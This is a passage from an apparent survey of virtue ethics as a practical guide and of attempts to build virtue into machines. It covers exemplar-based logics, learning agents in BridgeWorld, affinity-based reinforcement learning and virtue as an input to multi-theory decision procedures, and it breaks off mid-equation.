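McDowell replaces the code with an ability to see which fact matters in a situation. For example, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She may have had several concerns that evening, but she acted on this one because her friend's trouble stood out to her as the fact that mattered. McDowell thinks no ranking of concerns drawn up in advance could do this for every situation. People can still teach this ability by showing a pupil a few cases and discussing why each action was the thing to do, and the pupil goes on to judge new ones. McDowell's argument therefore rules out a complete set of written rules, but not learning from examples.

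Hursthouse replies to the charge that virtue ethics gives no guidance by pointing to rules that use virtue and vice words, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is uncharitable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that vice words are especially useful because there are so many, such as "inconsiderate", "presumptuous", "short-sighted" and "grasping". Hal could get some definite advice from these words, though no clear answer on whether to break in. It would be inconsiderate to leave without a note, grasping to keep his money when Carla may be unable to afford a replacement, and short-sighted not to check how much insulin she has left.

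To follow such rules, a person must already know what counts as grasping. Virtue ethicists answer that other theories need judgement too. Utilitarians and deontologists once hoped for rules that even someone without virtue could apply correctly. But in the medical ethics of the 1960s and 1970s, people who agreed on the general rules increasingly took opposite sides on controversial cases, and many utilitarians and deontologists have since given up that hope. So virtue ethics is not the only theory that needs judgement, but some theories can need more of it than others. For example, Hal has much less to work out when he applies "do not enter a house without permission" than when he applies "do not be selfish".

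### Finding the virtuous person

A second objection is that the advice is circular. Hal should do what a virtuous person would do, but a virtuous person is one who reliably does what is right, so Hal must know what is right before he can identify a virtuous person. McAleer (2010), in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, reports Hursthouse's answer that every criterion needs further specification. A consequentialist has to say which consequences are best, and a virtue ethicist has to say which traits are virtues. If she can do so without mentioning right action, the advice is not circular.

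Many followers of Aristotle define the virtues as the traits a human being needs to flourish. They also hold that a flourishing life consists partly of virtuous activity, so a life of wealth and pleasure without it is wasted. On this view, an observer cannot measure flourishing without making moral judgements. Someone who doubts that honesty is a virtue will probably also doubt that a flourishing life requires it.

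Zagzebski avoids the circle by pointing to examples of good people instead of defining the good person. People could point to gold and refer to the right metal long before anyone knew its atomic structure. Similarly, she says, they can point to Confucius or Francis of Assisi and mean "people like that", then learn from stories and psychological research what makes such people good. This works only if people generally admire the right individuals. Zagzebski argues that admiration deserves the same kind of trust as vision or memory if it survives reflection and other people's criticism. She accepts that a community could still be so wrong about its exemplars that its concept of the good is mistaken, whereas nothing comparable could happen with gold.

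Cultures and philosophers also disagree about which traits are virtues. Nietzsche, for instance, doubted that pity was one. Rules drawn from virtue words give a verdict only once somebody has chosen the words, and the rules do not determine whose choice is correct. Even people who agree that a trait is a virtue may disagree about what it requires. Julia Driver holds that a modest person must underestimate herself, while Swanton thinks that she need only avoid things like boasting and drawing attention to herself. A brilliant surgeon who knows exactly how good she is and never mentions it is modest on Swanton's account but not on Driver's.

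The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies to the objection that cultures disagree about the virtues. The first is that deontologists and utilitarians have the same problem, because cultures also disagree about rules of conduct and about what makes people happy, and that lists of virtues vary less than rules do. The second, from Martha Nussbaum, is that cultures share the virtues and differ only in their local understanding of them. Nussbaum's reply may answer relativism, but it gives little help to someone deciding what to do, because the right action depends on the local understanding.

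### When virtues conflict

McDowell denies that honesty and kindness really conflict, even though honesty may favour telling someone a hurtful truth while kindness favours silence. He has also ruled out any ranking that would decide between them in advance. He argues that kindness is more than a tendency to spare people's feelings, because someone who spares them at the cost of another person's rights has not acted well. A fully kind person must also recognise when fairness matters more. McDowell concludes that nobody can have one virtue fully without having all of them, and that the names of the virtues refer to different uses of a single sensitivity.

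That helps only people who have every virtue. Curzer (2023) objects that if only perfect people are virtuous, then nobody is. He describes Algernon, who handles physical risk and bodily pleasure well but handles money and anger less well than he should. Most people would call him courageous and temperate. If they are right, a person can have some virtues without others, and to different degrees, and Algernon cannot rely on his courage to know when generosity should come first.

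Swanton instead judges whether an act is virtuous overall, and argues that the same virtue can count for an act in one case and against it in another. In one example, Tim is at a conference and kindly leaves a discussion he badly wants to join so that he can talk to a lonely stranger. But the stranger could have made more effort to amuse himself, and Tim always sacrifices his own interests in this way and has repeatedly broken a resolution to stop. Swanton says that the kindness of the act makes it worse in this case. If she is right, one cannot find the right action by adding up fixed scores for each option's kindness, honesty and courage.

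Some conflicts may have no solution. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother in Auschwitz has to choose which of her two children will live. Swanton thinks that Sophie might still act rightly if, for example, she chooses as a good mother would or with the calm and strength that the situation demands. This could guide how she chooses but not which child she chooses. Deontologists face similar conflicts between duties. Utilitarians mostly avoid them by measuring everything on one scale, but a virtue ethicist may think this ignores the conflict.

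### The liar who keeps a list

In 2003 the philosopher Robert Johnson raised a problem that remains even if everybody agrees about who is virtuous. A habitual liar wants to become honest, so he writes down the lies he tells and thinks about them. The argument, which McAleer sets out, is:

1. An action is right if and only if a fully virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances.
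2. The liar ought to keep his list, so keeping it is right.
3. A fully virtuous person is honest and would not keep such a list.
4. By the first premise, then, keeping the list is not right, which contradicts the second.

The same reasoning applies to a glutton who avoids the ice cream aisle, where a temperate person could shop safely. It also applies to feelings. Aristotle thought that people who have behaved disgracefully should be ashamed, but a virtuous person would never have done anything to be ashamed of.

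In *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, Tiberius proposes changing the first premise so that an action is right if it follows the virtuous person's reasons, even if it doesn't copy her behaviour. An honest person cares about keeping her character good, and the liar can act on the same concern by keeping his list. McAleer doubts that wanting to acquire a virtue is the same reason as wanting to maintain one. He also warns that if reasons are described broadly enough for both people to share them, too many actions will count as right. For example, in the television series *Dexter*, a serial killer hunts criminals who have escaped punishment, and his stepsister is a police detective. Both care about justice and making their city safer, but they act on those reasons in very different ways.

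McAleer offers several repairs of his own. One defines wrong actions instead of right ones, as what a fully vicious person would do in character. A vicious person makes no effort to improve, so the liar would be wrong to make none. But a vicious shopkeeper who gives the correct change because the customer is counting it also acts in character, so the definition seems to make that wrong too.

Another repair leaves Hursthouse's criterion unchanged and accepts that keeping the list is wrong but still good to do. McAleer compares the liar to a smoker who cuts down from two packs a day to half a pack, which is progress even though he ought not to smoke at all. McAleer accepts that, on this view, knowing an action is wrong does not settle whether to do it. Hursthouse's criterion therefore gives the liar the wrong advice unless he also considers what would be good.

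In *Virtues for the Imperfect*, Nieswandt and Hlobil argue that Johnson misunderstands what a fully virtuous person is like. She has dispositions to improve herself and avoid temptation, but they never show in her actions because she has no faults to correct, just as a working sprinkler system never sprays if the building never catches fire. The reply is good if we can make sense of what she would do with a fault like the liar's, though a person with that fault would no longer be fully virtuous.

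The objection is mainly a problem for Hursthouse. Slote can approve of the list because the liar's motive is admirable, and Swanton can approve if keeping it hits the target of some virtue, no matter who does it. Zagzebski concedes that ordinary people may have reasons that do not apply to exemplars, and treats this as a detail that a general theory leaves out.

### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

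Hal cannot work out every consequence of breaking in before he collapses. Critics have rejected act utilitarianism because of practical difficulties like this. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such critics fail to separate an account of what makes actions right, now usually called a criterion of rightness, from a procedure for making decisions. An act utilitarian can keep total welfare as the criterion and still advise people to decide by habit or simple rules, because calculation is slow and unreliable. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls this kind of view indirect utilitarianism and associates it with R. M. Hare and Peter Railton.

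Several virtue ethicists also distinguish a criterion for judging actions from a method for choosing them. Swanton says that her criterion is not a method of guiding action, and that an agent need not always aim directly at a virtue's target. Zagzebski compares a moral theory to a map of the world, which helps people understand the whole but not find their way across town. Others, following Elizabeth Anscombe, would drop the idea of right action and describe actions only in terms such as "honest", "unjust" or "cowardly".

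Bales's distinction answers the objection that virtue ethics can't be codified, since it can be true that a virtuous person would break in even if nobody can write rules that identify every such case. It does not answer the other objections, because they concern the criterion itself. The circularity and the disagreement over virtues leave it unclear what the criterion requires. When a conflict has no solution, the criterion may not select any action. Hursthouse's criterion also gives the wrong verdict on Johnson's liar, whatever method he uses to decide.

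The utilitarian criterion also has gaps, since people disagree about what welfare is and how to add it up. But once two utilitarians have settled those questions, the facts determine which action is right, even if nobody can discover all of them. Two virtue ethicists could accept the same list of virtues and the same facts about Hal and Carla, and still disagree about whether taking the insulin was selfish. Swanton admits that settling such a dispute may require a full account of what "selfish" means. The utilitarian criterion is therefore more definite, but that does not make it correct. McDowell suspects that people feel something like utilitarianism must be right partly because they assume there has to be a decision procedure.

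The two theories are closer as practical guides. At Carla's door, a utilitarian may rely on a rule such as "break in only to save a life", and a virtue ethicist on "do not be reckless with other people's safety". Both need judgement to apply their rules. The utilitarian can check hers more easily, because she can look at how similar cases turned out, and someone with little moral sensitivity could do much of that work. A virtue ethicist usually has to ask people of good judgement, and needs some judgement to recognise them. Swanton's account is a partial exception, because anyone can observe whether Carla got her replacement in time. Virtue ethics may guide a person who already has some virtue about as well as utilitarianism does, but it offers much less to someone without any.

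## Ways of turning virtue into something a machine can compute

A program starts without any virtue, so it cannot use advice that helps only people who already have some. Its builders must substitute something computable for good character. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) traces the difficulty to virtue ethics' reliance on a human picture of moral life, one of flourishing, reasoning and emotion within a culture and its traditions. No builder has tried to compute all of that. Builders have instead used the conduct of admirable agents, dispositions that change with experience, rewards for certain actions, weights on competing values, or descriptions of character in ordinary language.

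### Copying admirable agents

Zagzebski's view that people find out what goodness is by pointing to those they admire suits a programmer, because nobody has to define virtue first. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, expressed part of her theory in a formal logic with operators for what an agent believes, desires and intends. An agent in this logic learns as follows:

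1. It admires another agent's action if it is pleased and believes that the action had a positive total utility. The total is the value of the facts that the action brought about, minus the value of the facts that it ended, summed over a fixed period.
2. It treats the other agent as an exemplar once it has admired that agent's actions n times.
3. It ascribes a trait to the exemplar if the exemplar has done the same type of thing in at least m situations. It also generalises from those situations. If the exemplar was honest with Jack and honest with Jill, the trait is honesty with anyone.
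4. It adopts the trait, and from then on performs that type of action whenever the general description fits.

Govindarajulu and colleagues set their test in a small marketplace. A seller owns one new item and one old item and describes both accurately. A second agent watches, learns a trait from the seller, and then describes an item of its own accurately when asked. The theorem prover took 3.6 seconds to produce this result. The program was told in advance that the second agent considered the seller an exemplar, so the test covered learning a trait but not the admiration that is supposed to come first.

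The learned trait is also narrower than honesty. Under this trait, an agent should say something if it believes that the statement is true and that saying it has positive utility. An honest seller admits that an item is old even when the admission does more harm than good, but the trait does not require her to.

Utility also enters the first step, since it determines which actions the agent can admire. An earlier formal account by Thomas Hurka defines virtue as loving good states of affairs and hating bad ones. Govindarajulu and colleagues pass over it partly because nobody had shown that it differs from formal versions of consequentialism. Their own account is open to the same doubt, because someone has to supply the utilities first. They list the source of the utilities and the treatment of uncertainty as open problems.

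*One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018), which the same three researchers wrote a few months earlier, let an agent admire an action only if it had no bad effects at all. Nobody could then admire Hal for taking the insulin, however careful he was, because Carla loses something by it. That seems too strict, but the earlier version defined traits better. It required the exemplar to act the same way in a large fraction of the situations where it could have done otherwise. The later version only counts how many times the exemplar acted that way, so if m is 10, somebody who tells the truth ten times and lies ninety times has both the trait of telling the truth and the trait of lying.

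Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, use exemplars to limit what a machine may do. Their system looks for the policy that performs its task best among those that satisfy a moral constraint. They keep the task and the constraint in separate modules, because small changes to a single objective that mixes the two can change behaviour unpredictably. Under the virtue constraint, the system may take action a in state s only if

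some exemplary trajectory contains action a in state s,

where a trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions.

Svegliato and colleagues tried this on a simulated car. On each road, the car observes whether there are few pedestrians (probability 0.8) or many (0.2), and then drives at the speed limit, 10 miles per hour below it or 10 above it. "Cautious" exemplars drive at the limit when there are few pedestrians and below it when there are many. "Proactive" exemplars avoid highways and crowded places such as the school. For comparison, they also gave the car lists of forbidden states, as a simple model of the theory that right and wrong depend on divine commands. The table shows how much performance the car loses under each constraint on three trips, as a percentage of the unconstrained car's performance. The loss is mostly extra time.

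| Constraint | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: driving above the limit | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden: the same, and driving at the limit among many pedestrians | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Cautious and proactive exemplars | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Following the cautious exemplars slows the car exactly as much as following the longer list of prohibitions. Both constraints set the same maximum speed, and a car designed to minimize travel time will drive at that speed. On these trips, a tester could not tell whether the car was following the exemplars or the prohibitions.

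The last row does not fit the printed definition, which allows an action if any exemplar performed it. Adding exemplars can then only widen the choice, so the cost should fall or stay the same. Instead it rises on all three trips, to more than four times as much on the second. The numbers would make sense if the program required every action to be both cautious and proactive. That different rule is a less plausible account of learning from several good people, who will often have handled the same situation differently.

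Under either rule, the car has no permitted action in a state that no exemplar has ever met. Practical wisdom is valuable mainly in such situations. Svegliato and colleagues describe their ethical frameworks as simplified and encourage others to build subtler ones. In their study, seven planning and robotics experts worked faster (24 minutes against 45) and made fewer mistakes with the framework than with a modified reward. The study used the framework's version of duties, so it provides no evidence about virtue.

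A machine can deal with new situations by inferring what an exemplar was trying to achieve and then pursuing that goal. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, propose that machines should learn from exemplars through inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from observed behaviour to a reward that would explain it. They give no implementation. Vishwanath and Omlin (2026), in *Fog of Love*, object that human demonstrations can hardly cover every scenario and that the algorithms may not reach an answer.

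All of these methods rely on someone else to choose the exemplars. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* accepts imperfect teachers, such as human demonstrations, selected data or simple heuristics. The learner is supposed to refine what it learns from them by interacting with others. Designers then don't need to find a perfectly virtuous exemplar, but they still have to recognise which refinements are improvements.

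### Dispositions that change with experience

A builder who has no exemplar can let the machine develop its own habits. Early work of this kind concentrated on judging cases. Marcello Guarini trained neural networks to classify actions as permissible or impermissible without explicit principles. Howard and Muntean wanted to evolve populations of networks until some had a good set of virtues. Their 2017 system was the only one with any virtue ethics in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, considers Howard and Muntean's plan practically infeasible, and notes that their only results came from networks that learned to spot anomalies in moral data.

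Stenseke built agents that act. They live in BridgeWorld, a simulation with a central island and four others, only one of which has food at any time. Each day, every agent crosses a bridge to look for food and has a 0.1 chance of falling into the water. It then eats one unit of energy, and starves if it has less than one left. The agents meet three kinds of request, and each one tests a virtue:

- Another agent asks where the food is. The agent tells the truth if its honesty is above 0 and it knows the answer, and lies if its honesty is below 0.
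- An agent in the water calls for help. Another agent that crossed the same bridge attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than the current "stream level", a random number between −1 and +1.
- A hungry agent begs for food. The agent shares if its generosity is above 0.

The agents in Stenseke's experiment have only three numbers, one for each virtue, ranging from −1 (deficiency) to +1 (excess). Stenseke's general design is much richer, with one network to recognise which virtue a situation calls for, a network for each virtue and another to interpret the outcome.

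For courage, one can work out where the mean lies. At stream level s, a rescue succeeds with probability (1 − s)/2, and if it fails both agents die. The expected number of deaths is therefore

2 × (1 + s)/2 = 1 + s.

If nobody attempts a rescue, one agent dies. A rescue saves lives on average whenever s is below 0, and an agent with a courage of 0 attempts a rescue in exactly those cases. Because of how Stenseke scaled the numbers, an agent at the midpoint between cowardice and recklessness therefore acts as a utilitarian would. Aristotle's mean need not match the utilitarian rule, since a brave person might accept worse odds for her own child.

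The agents learn from a score that Stenseke calls eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for flourishing. If the score rises after an agent responds to a request, the virtue moves 0.1 further in the direction it already leans, and if the score falls, the virtue moves back. Designers choose what the score measures. In one version, an agent's score rises when it protects its own food and safety. In another, it rises with praise from other agents and falls with blame. The last version combines selfish and selfless aims. Stenseke ran each version ten times, with 100 agents and 1,000 days per run. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of an agent that had the same aim and a higher score.

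| Agents' aim | Death rate | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.452 | – |
| Selfish | 3.037 | 4.076 |
| Praise and blame | 2.218 | 2.286 |
| Selfish and selfless | 1.843 | 1.803 |

The rates appear to be deaths per day divided by five, the scaling in Stenseke's graphs, because about ten agents fall into the water every day and selfish agents never rescue anyone.

The hybrid agents did best. Agents that sought praise did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing, because the others praised every rescue and every gift, including the suicidal ones. Copying helped the hybrid agents a little and made the selfish ones much worse. By Stenseke's definition, a selfish agent's exemplar is a more successful egoist, so the value of copying an exemplar depends on the agent's aim. Selection also affected the results. The offspring of two other agents replaced most of those that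 died, and each had the average of its parents' virtues. Even the agents that did not learn became less courageous and less generous, because the self-sacrificing ones died first.

Stenseke considers the objection that his model is really consequentialist, since its agents learn from outcomes. He answers that outcomes only shape an agent's character, which then produces its actions. This does distinguish his agents from a machine that calculates the consequences of each action. But an indirect utilitarian would also be willing to train agents this way, and Stenseke judges the result by the number of deaths, which he acknowledges is a crude utilitarian measure. His answer therefore shows that the agents have something like a character, but not that virtue ethics explains why that character is good.

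The agents' character is simplistic. Unlike a generous person, an agent with a generosity above 0 gives food to any beggar without checking how much it has. If it has 1.25 units left, the size of one gift, it gives them all away and starves the same day. Each kind of request also involves only one virtue, so no agent ever has to choose between honesty and kindness. Stenseke acknowledges this simplification, and also that honesty in BridgeWorld may be simply good rather than a mean between two extremes.

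Relying on learned habits can also make a machine less predictable. Govindarajulu and colleagues hoped that stable traits would make virtuous robots easier for people to understand and predict. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) objects that systems built only on learning and habituation, including those of Guarini and of Howard and Muntean, lose that consistency and predictability. Both can be right, because a trait can be stable once an agent has it even though nobody can foresee which traits the training will produce.

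### Rewards and affinities

A builder who uses reinforcement learning can try to put virtue into the reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) did this for three simple games in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one of the games, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The players remember only the previous round and learn over 10,000 rounds.

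A selfish player learns from the payoffs themselves. Tennant and colleagues replaced them with moral rewards for the other players. The utilitarian's reward is the sum of both payoffs. The deontologist loses 5 points for defecting against someone who cooperated in the previous round. They gave virtue ethics three versions:

- The equality player receives 1 − |own payoff − partner's payoff| / (own payoff + partner's payoff).
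- The kindness player receives 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.
- The mixed player receives the average of the two, with kindness rescaled to a maximum of 1.

Applied to a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, these formulas give the following rewards.

| Player, partner | Payoffs | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
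| Cooperate, defect | 1, 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The equality player gets the maximum reward when both players defect and end up equally badly off. The kindness player gets the same reward whether its partner cooperates or exploits it, so it has no reason to distinguish between the two. Aristotle would call that a vice of excess. The mixed player at least prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but when its partner defects, it also does better in any single round by cooperating than by defecting too.

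It is hard to see what makes these rewards virtues. Tennant and colleagues classify the equality reward as consequentialist and the kindness reward as a norm, and note that virtues can have either kind of foundation. They call both rewards "internal" because they come from the agent's own values and not from society. But the learning does not depend on where a reward came from. A deontologist with an unconditional duty to cooperate would have the same reward as the kindness player, up to a constant, and would learn the same behaviour. One of their three measures of social outcomes is also the equality player's own reward, added up over time, so a good score on that measure shows that the equality player learned what it was rewarded for.

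Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, wanted something besides the reward to encourage virtue, because a system that depends entirely on rewards looks consequentialist. They proposed affinity-based reinforcement learning, in which designers specify how often a virtuous agent would take each action. The agent then maximises

J = expected reward − λ × L,

where L is the average squared difference between the agent's probability of taking each action and the probability that the designers specified. The number λ determines how much the difference matters. A delivery van can follow the same method and prefer right turns because they are safer, even if its reward depends only on how soon it arrives.

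Vishwanath and colleagues took their main example from the video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player is an immigration officer who checks documents, earns a salary and has to pay for the family's food and heating. Some people at the border offer bribes. The moral problem builds up over many small decisions, and the researchers prefer this kind of problem to extreme dilemmas such as the trolley problem.

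Suppose the designers want the officer to refuse bribes 95% of the time, and that accepting one brings Δ more reward than refusing. If there are only these two actions, the agent does best by refusing with probability

p = 0.95 − Δ / (2λ),

or 0 or 1 if the formula goes outside that range. With λ = 10, the agent refuses 90% of the bribes worth 1, 75% of those worth 4 and 45% of those worth 10. Raising λ brings all of these closer to 95%.

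Vishwanath and Omlin later ran this kind of agent in a simplified version of the game, and *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* reports the pattern the formula predicts. The agent acted honestly more often as λ grew, approaching the frequency the designers had specified. The experiment was limited to a single agent in a simple environment, and the results depended heavily on the choice of λ and the target.

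An officer with a 95% target is not honest in the ordinary sense. However large λ is, the agent still takes one bribe in twenty, with no reason for choosing that one over the others. For any fixed λ, it also takes more bribes as they get larger. The agent always weighs the money, which McDowell's virtuous person would not count as a reason at all. Vishwanath and colleagues suggested that the target should vary with the situation, so that an officer with a dying relative might act differently from one whose family is well. This would match practical wisdom better, but the designers would have to use their own judgment to set the target for each state.

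The 2026 successor uses situation-dependent targets. Vishwanath and Omlin turned *Fog of Love*, a board game about a couple, into a simulation for two learning agents. Each agent has private goals for some of six traits, including discipline, sincerity and gentleness, and both need to be satisfied with the relationship. In each scene, both agents choose one of three options, and each option raises or lowers certain traits. Both usually gain if they choose the same option. They can see each other's current traits but not each other's goals. Agents trained with a standard method neither reached their own goals nor cooperated well, but agents with situation-dependent affinities did better at both.

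This is a harder problem than refusing bribes, and the result shows that affinities still help when another agent's choices matter. It is weaker evidence about virtue, because the game assigns the trait goals at random and they can be negative. A player may have to reach an extraversion of −5 or a sensitivity of −7, so an agent can succeed by becoming insensitive. The experiment tests whether an agent can develop the character it was assigned, and whoever writes the goals has to judge whether that character is good.

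### Weights, rankings and descriptions in words

In other systems, virtue only determines how much weight other considerations get. Stenseke describes one such system, a controller for automated vehicles by Thornton and colleagues. It represents consequentialism by treating the vehicle's goals as costs, and deontology by treating traffic laws as constraints. The vehicle's social role determines the weights, so an ambulance carrying a dying patient may run a red light but a delivery van in a hurry may not.

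The idea fits Aristotle's view that virtues are the qualities that enable a thing to perform its function well. It also lets vehicles behave differently under the same laws and with the same map, without anyone writing a new rule for each one. But Stenseke objects that it leaves out virtuous traits and learning. Two ambulance drivers have the same role, but one may be reckless. The weights in this controller describe what society expects of an ambulance, which is closer to a professional duty than to character.

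A ranking of values can also represent virtue, without using numbers. Bench-Capon proposed in 2020 to build virtue from an ordering of values, a method close to the one he and Atkinson had applied to the Lost Insulin case. A selfish Hal ranks his own life above Carla's, a fair Hal ranks them equally, and each ranking leads to a characteristic pattern of choices. The ranking captures what someone puts first, which is part of what people mean by character, but not what they notice. A Hal who values Carla's life as highly as his own but never thinks that she might need the insulin will do the same as the selfish Hal. And if McDowell is right that no ranking drawn up in advance gives the right answer in every situation, a virtuous person has no fixed ordering for a machine to copy.

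With language models, developers can describe character in words and leave the interpretation to the model. Dubey and colleagues did this on a small scale by instructing GPT-4o-mini to reason from Aristotle's mean and practical wisdom. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models does it on a much larger scale, describing the judgement and practical wisdom the company wants the models to have. Earlier programs could not apply rules that use vice words such as "grasping", but a model trained on a vast amount of human writing already has some competence with them. However, testers cannot check the model's behaviour by reading the description, as they can with the simulated car's table of exemplary actions, so they have to judge from what the model does whether it has the character described.

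### Imitation and possession

Many philosophers would say that none of these systems has a virtue, however well it behaves, because none meets all of Aristotle's conditions for acting justly. A simulated car that drives slowly past a school because an exemplar did so may have the settled disposition Aristotle requires, but it does not care about the children. Akrout and Steinbauer (2020) argue in *Machine Ethics* that virtue requires good intentions as well as good acts. They add that people can assess an act afterwards but cannot observe an intention, and often cannot explain their own.

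One proposal is to train machines on reasons as well as actions, as a parent does by saying "don't do that because you may hurt someone" instead of just "don't do that". The machine would first make a decision and explain it, then train further on data that includes the explanation. Developers could check whether the features it relies on are those that a virtuous person would consider, which would make some faults easier to find. However, a system can learn to produce admirable explanations just as it learned to produce admirable actions, so the explanations need testing too. Akrout and Steinbauer suggest keeping the input to a self-driving car the same, varying only the context, and seeing whether the decision changes.

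Builders mostly reply that they claim only a functional kind of virtue. Berberich and Diepold use "moral" the way AI researchers use "intelligent", to describe what a system can do. They count a machine as moral for practical purposes if people who interact with it cannot distinguish its moral behaviour from a human's. Vishwanath and colleagues set aside consciousness and moral agency, and say that artificial virtues differ from human ones. A search-and-rescue robot would be brave if it balanced risk and caution correctly, whether or not it felt fear.

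For a tester, this reply is largely right. People also judge one another's characters from what they say and do, and they call a colleague honest without first asking her to prove that she is conscious. But Berberich and Diepold's test is too easy, because someone who is honest only for fear of getting caught would pass it. A tester can expose him only by removing the risk of getting caught.

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* recommends that kind of test for machines. It treats virtues as habits that last when incentives, partners or surroundings change, and proposes reversing the incentives or replacing the partners, then measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The officer in *Papers, Please* would pass in part, because it stays mostly honest after a small change in incentives but not after a large one. With λ = 10, it refuses every bribe if refusing pays 1 more than accepting,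 and 90% of them if accepting pays 1 more.

The same approach can test motives without assuming anything about consciousness. Suppose the payoffs in Tennant and colleagues' game changed so that cooperating hurt the partner. A kind person would stop cooperating, but the kindness player would continue, because its reward depends on the name of the action and not on how the action affects anyone. The player therefore lacks benevolence even in the functional sense, which requires its behaviour to depend on the other player's good. Similarly, the generous agents in BridgeWorld respond the same way to a request for food whether or not the beggar is hungrier than they are.

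The functional reply does not satisfy every virtue ethicist. If a machine has no motives of its own, Slote's theory provides no basis for assessing it. Swanton's account is easier to apply, because a rescue in BridgeWorld can hit the target of benevolence whatever the rescuer's inner state. A tester who relies on functional dispositions has therefore already chosen between versions of virtue ethics, and should state that choice.

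## Whether virtue ethics can serve as an input alongside other theories

The choice between accounts such as Swanton's and Slote's also matters when adding virtue ethics to a procedure that uses several theories, because each provides the procedure with different information. Kolker and colleagues never tried virtue ethics in their hypothetical retrospection procedure, so the worked examples in this section are original analysis, not published results.

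### The critical questions applied to Hal

One outcome attacks another only if the answer to both critical questions is yes. Both questions concern the violation of a principle, so a virtue ethicist who wants to use them has to say what counts as a violation.

Take the simple version of the Lost Insulin case, and suppose that Hal either takes the insulin at once or waits out both hours. If he takes it, he will do so with contempt for Carla, and will leave money only to avoid prosecution. He has no bad motive for waiting. The table applies three accounts of virtue to this choice:

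- **Motive.** An outcome is a violation if Hal reached it by acting on a vicious motive.
- **Target.** An outcome is a violation if it misses the target of benevolence, which is here that both people live.
- **Likeness.** An outcome is worse if Hal acted less like an exemplar. Suppose that seven out of ten admirable people who knew what Hal knows would take the insulin and leave money, and that three would wait.

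| Outcome | Probability | Utility | Vicious motive | Misses target | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take: both live | 0.60 | 0 | Yes | No | 0.7 |
| Take: Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 | Yes | Yes | 0.7 |
| Take: Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 | Yes | Yes | 0.7 |
| Take: both die | 0.10 | −20 | Yes | Yes | 0.7 |
| Wait: both live | 0.16 | 0 | No | No | 0.3 |
| Wait: Hal dies | 0.84 | −10 | No | Yes | 0.3 |
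| *Non-acceptability of taking* | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Non-acceptability of waiting* | | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 | 1 |

Hal's contempt is the same whether Carla lives or dies, so all four outcomes of taking the insulin violate the principle equally. Both outcomes of waiting attack all four, as they would under an absolute rule against theft. The motive account differs from that rule only when the motive changes, since a careful Hal who takes the insulin still steals but shows no contempt. If Hal also waited out of contempt, perhaps because he could not bear to ask Carla for help, both options would violate the principle. Neither could then attack the other, and the account would not affect the choice.

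The target account behaves like utility, because its verdict depends on the outcome. The only outcome open to attack is the one in which Hal waits and dies. However, this result depends on which virtue the designers choose. If they choose consideration for Carla, with her survival as its target, the outcomes open to attack are those in which Hal takes the insulin and she dies. Those outcomes have a total probability of 0.25, and waiting is not open to attack.

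Each option has a single likeness number that applies to all its outcomes, so every outcome of taking attacks every outcome of waiting. The size of the difference between the two options' likenesses does not matter, so 0.51 and 0.49 would produce the same scores as 0.7 and 0.3.

These differences can change what the machine does. Suppose the designers use utilitarianism and an absolute rule against theft, ranked equally, and then add virtue ethics as a third theory. The scores below count each theory once against each outcome.

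| Third theory | Taking | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.84 | Wait |
| Virtue as motive | 2 | 0.84 | Wait |
| Virtue as target | 1 | 1.68 | Take |
| Virtue as likeness | 1 | 1.84 | Take |

So designers who say only that they have added virtue ethics have not specified what the machine will do. The motive account makes the same attacks as the rule against theft, and the target account makes the same attacks as utilitarianism, so adding either has the same effect as counting an existing theory twice. The 2023 measure avoids this double counting, but under it neither account would change anything in this case.

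### Generosity over two occasions

The 2025 planner by Kolker and colleagues requires each moral consideration to evaluate a single step, from one state through an action to the next state. The consideration's preferences must be transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Finally, moral worth must accumulate so that, roughly, a better step followed by a better continuation makes a better whole.

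Generosity can fail to meet these requirements. Suppose someone has two occasions to give money and can give £0 or £10 each time. Given her means, giving £10 in total would be generous, less would be stingy, and more would be wasteful.

| First gift | Second gift | Total | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

She should give £10 the second time if she gave nothing the first time, and nothing if she has already given £10. The second gift therefore can't be judged without knowing what she gave the first time.

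Nor can a designer solve the problem by choosing the scores more cleverly. Let r₁ be the score for a first gift and r₂ the score for a second gift. Then

[r₁(0) + r₂(10)] + [r₁(10) + r₂(0)] = [r₁(0) + r₂(0)] + [r₁(10) + r₂(10)],

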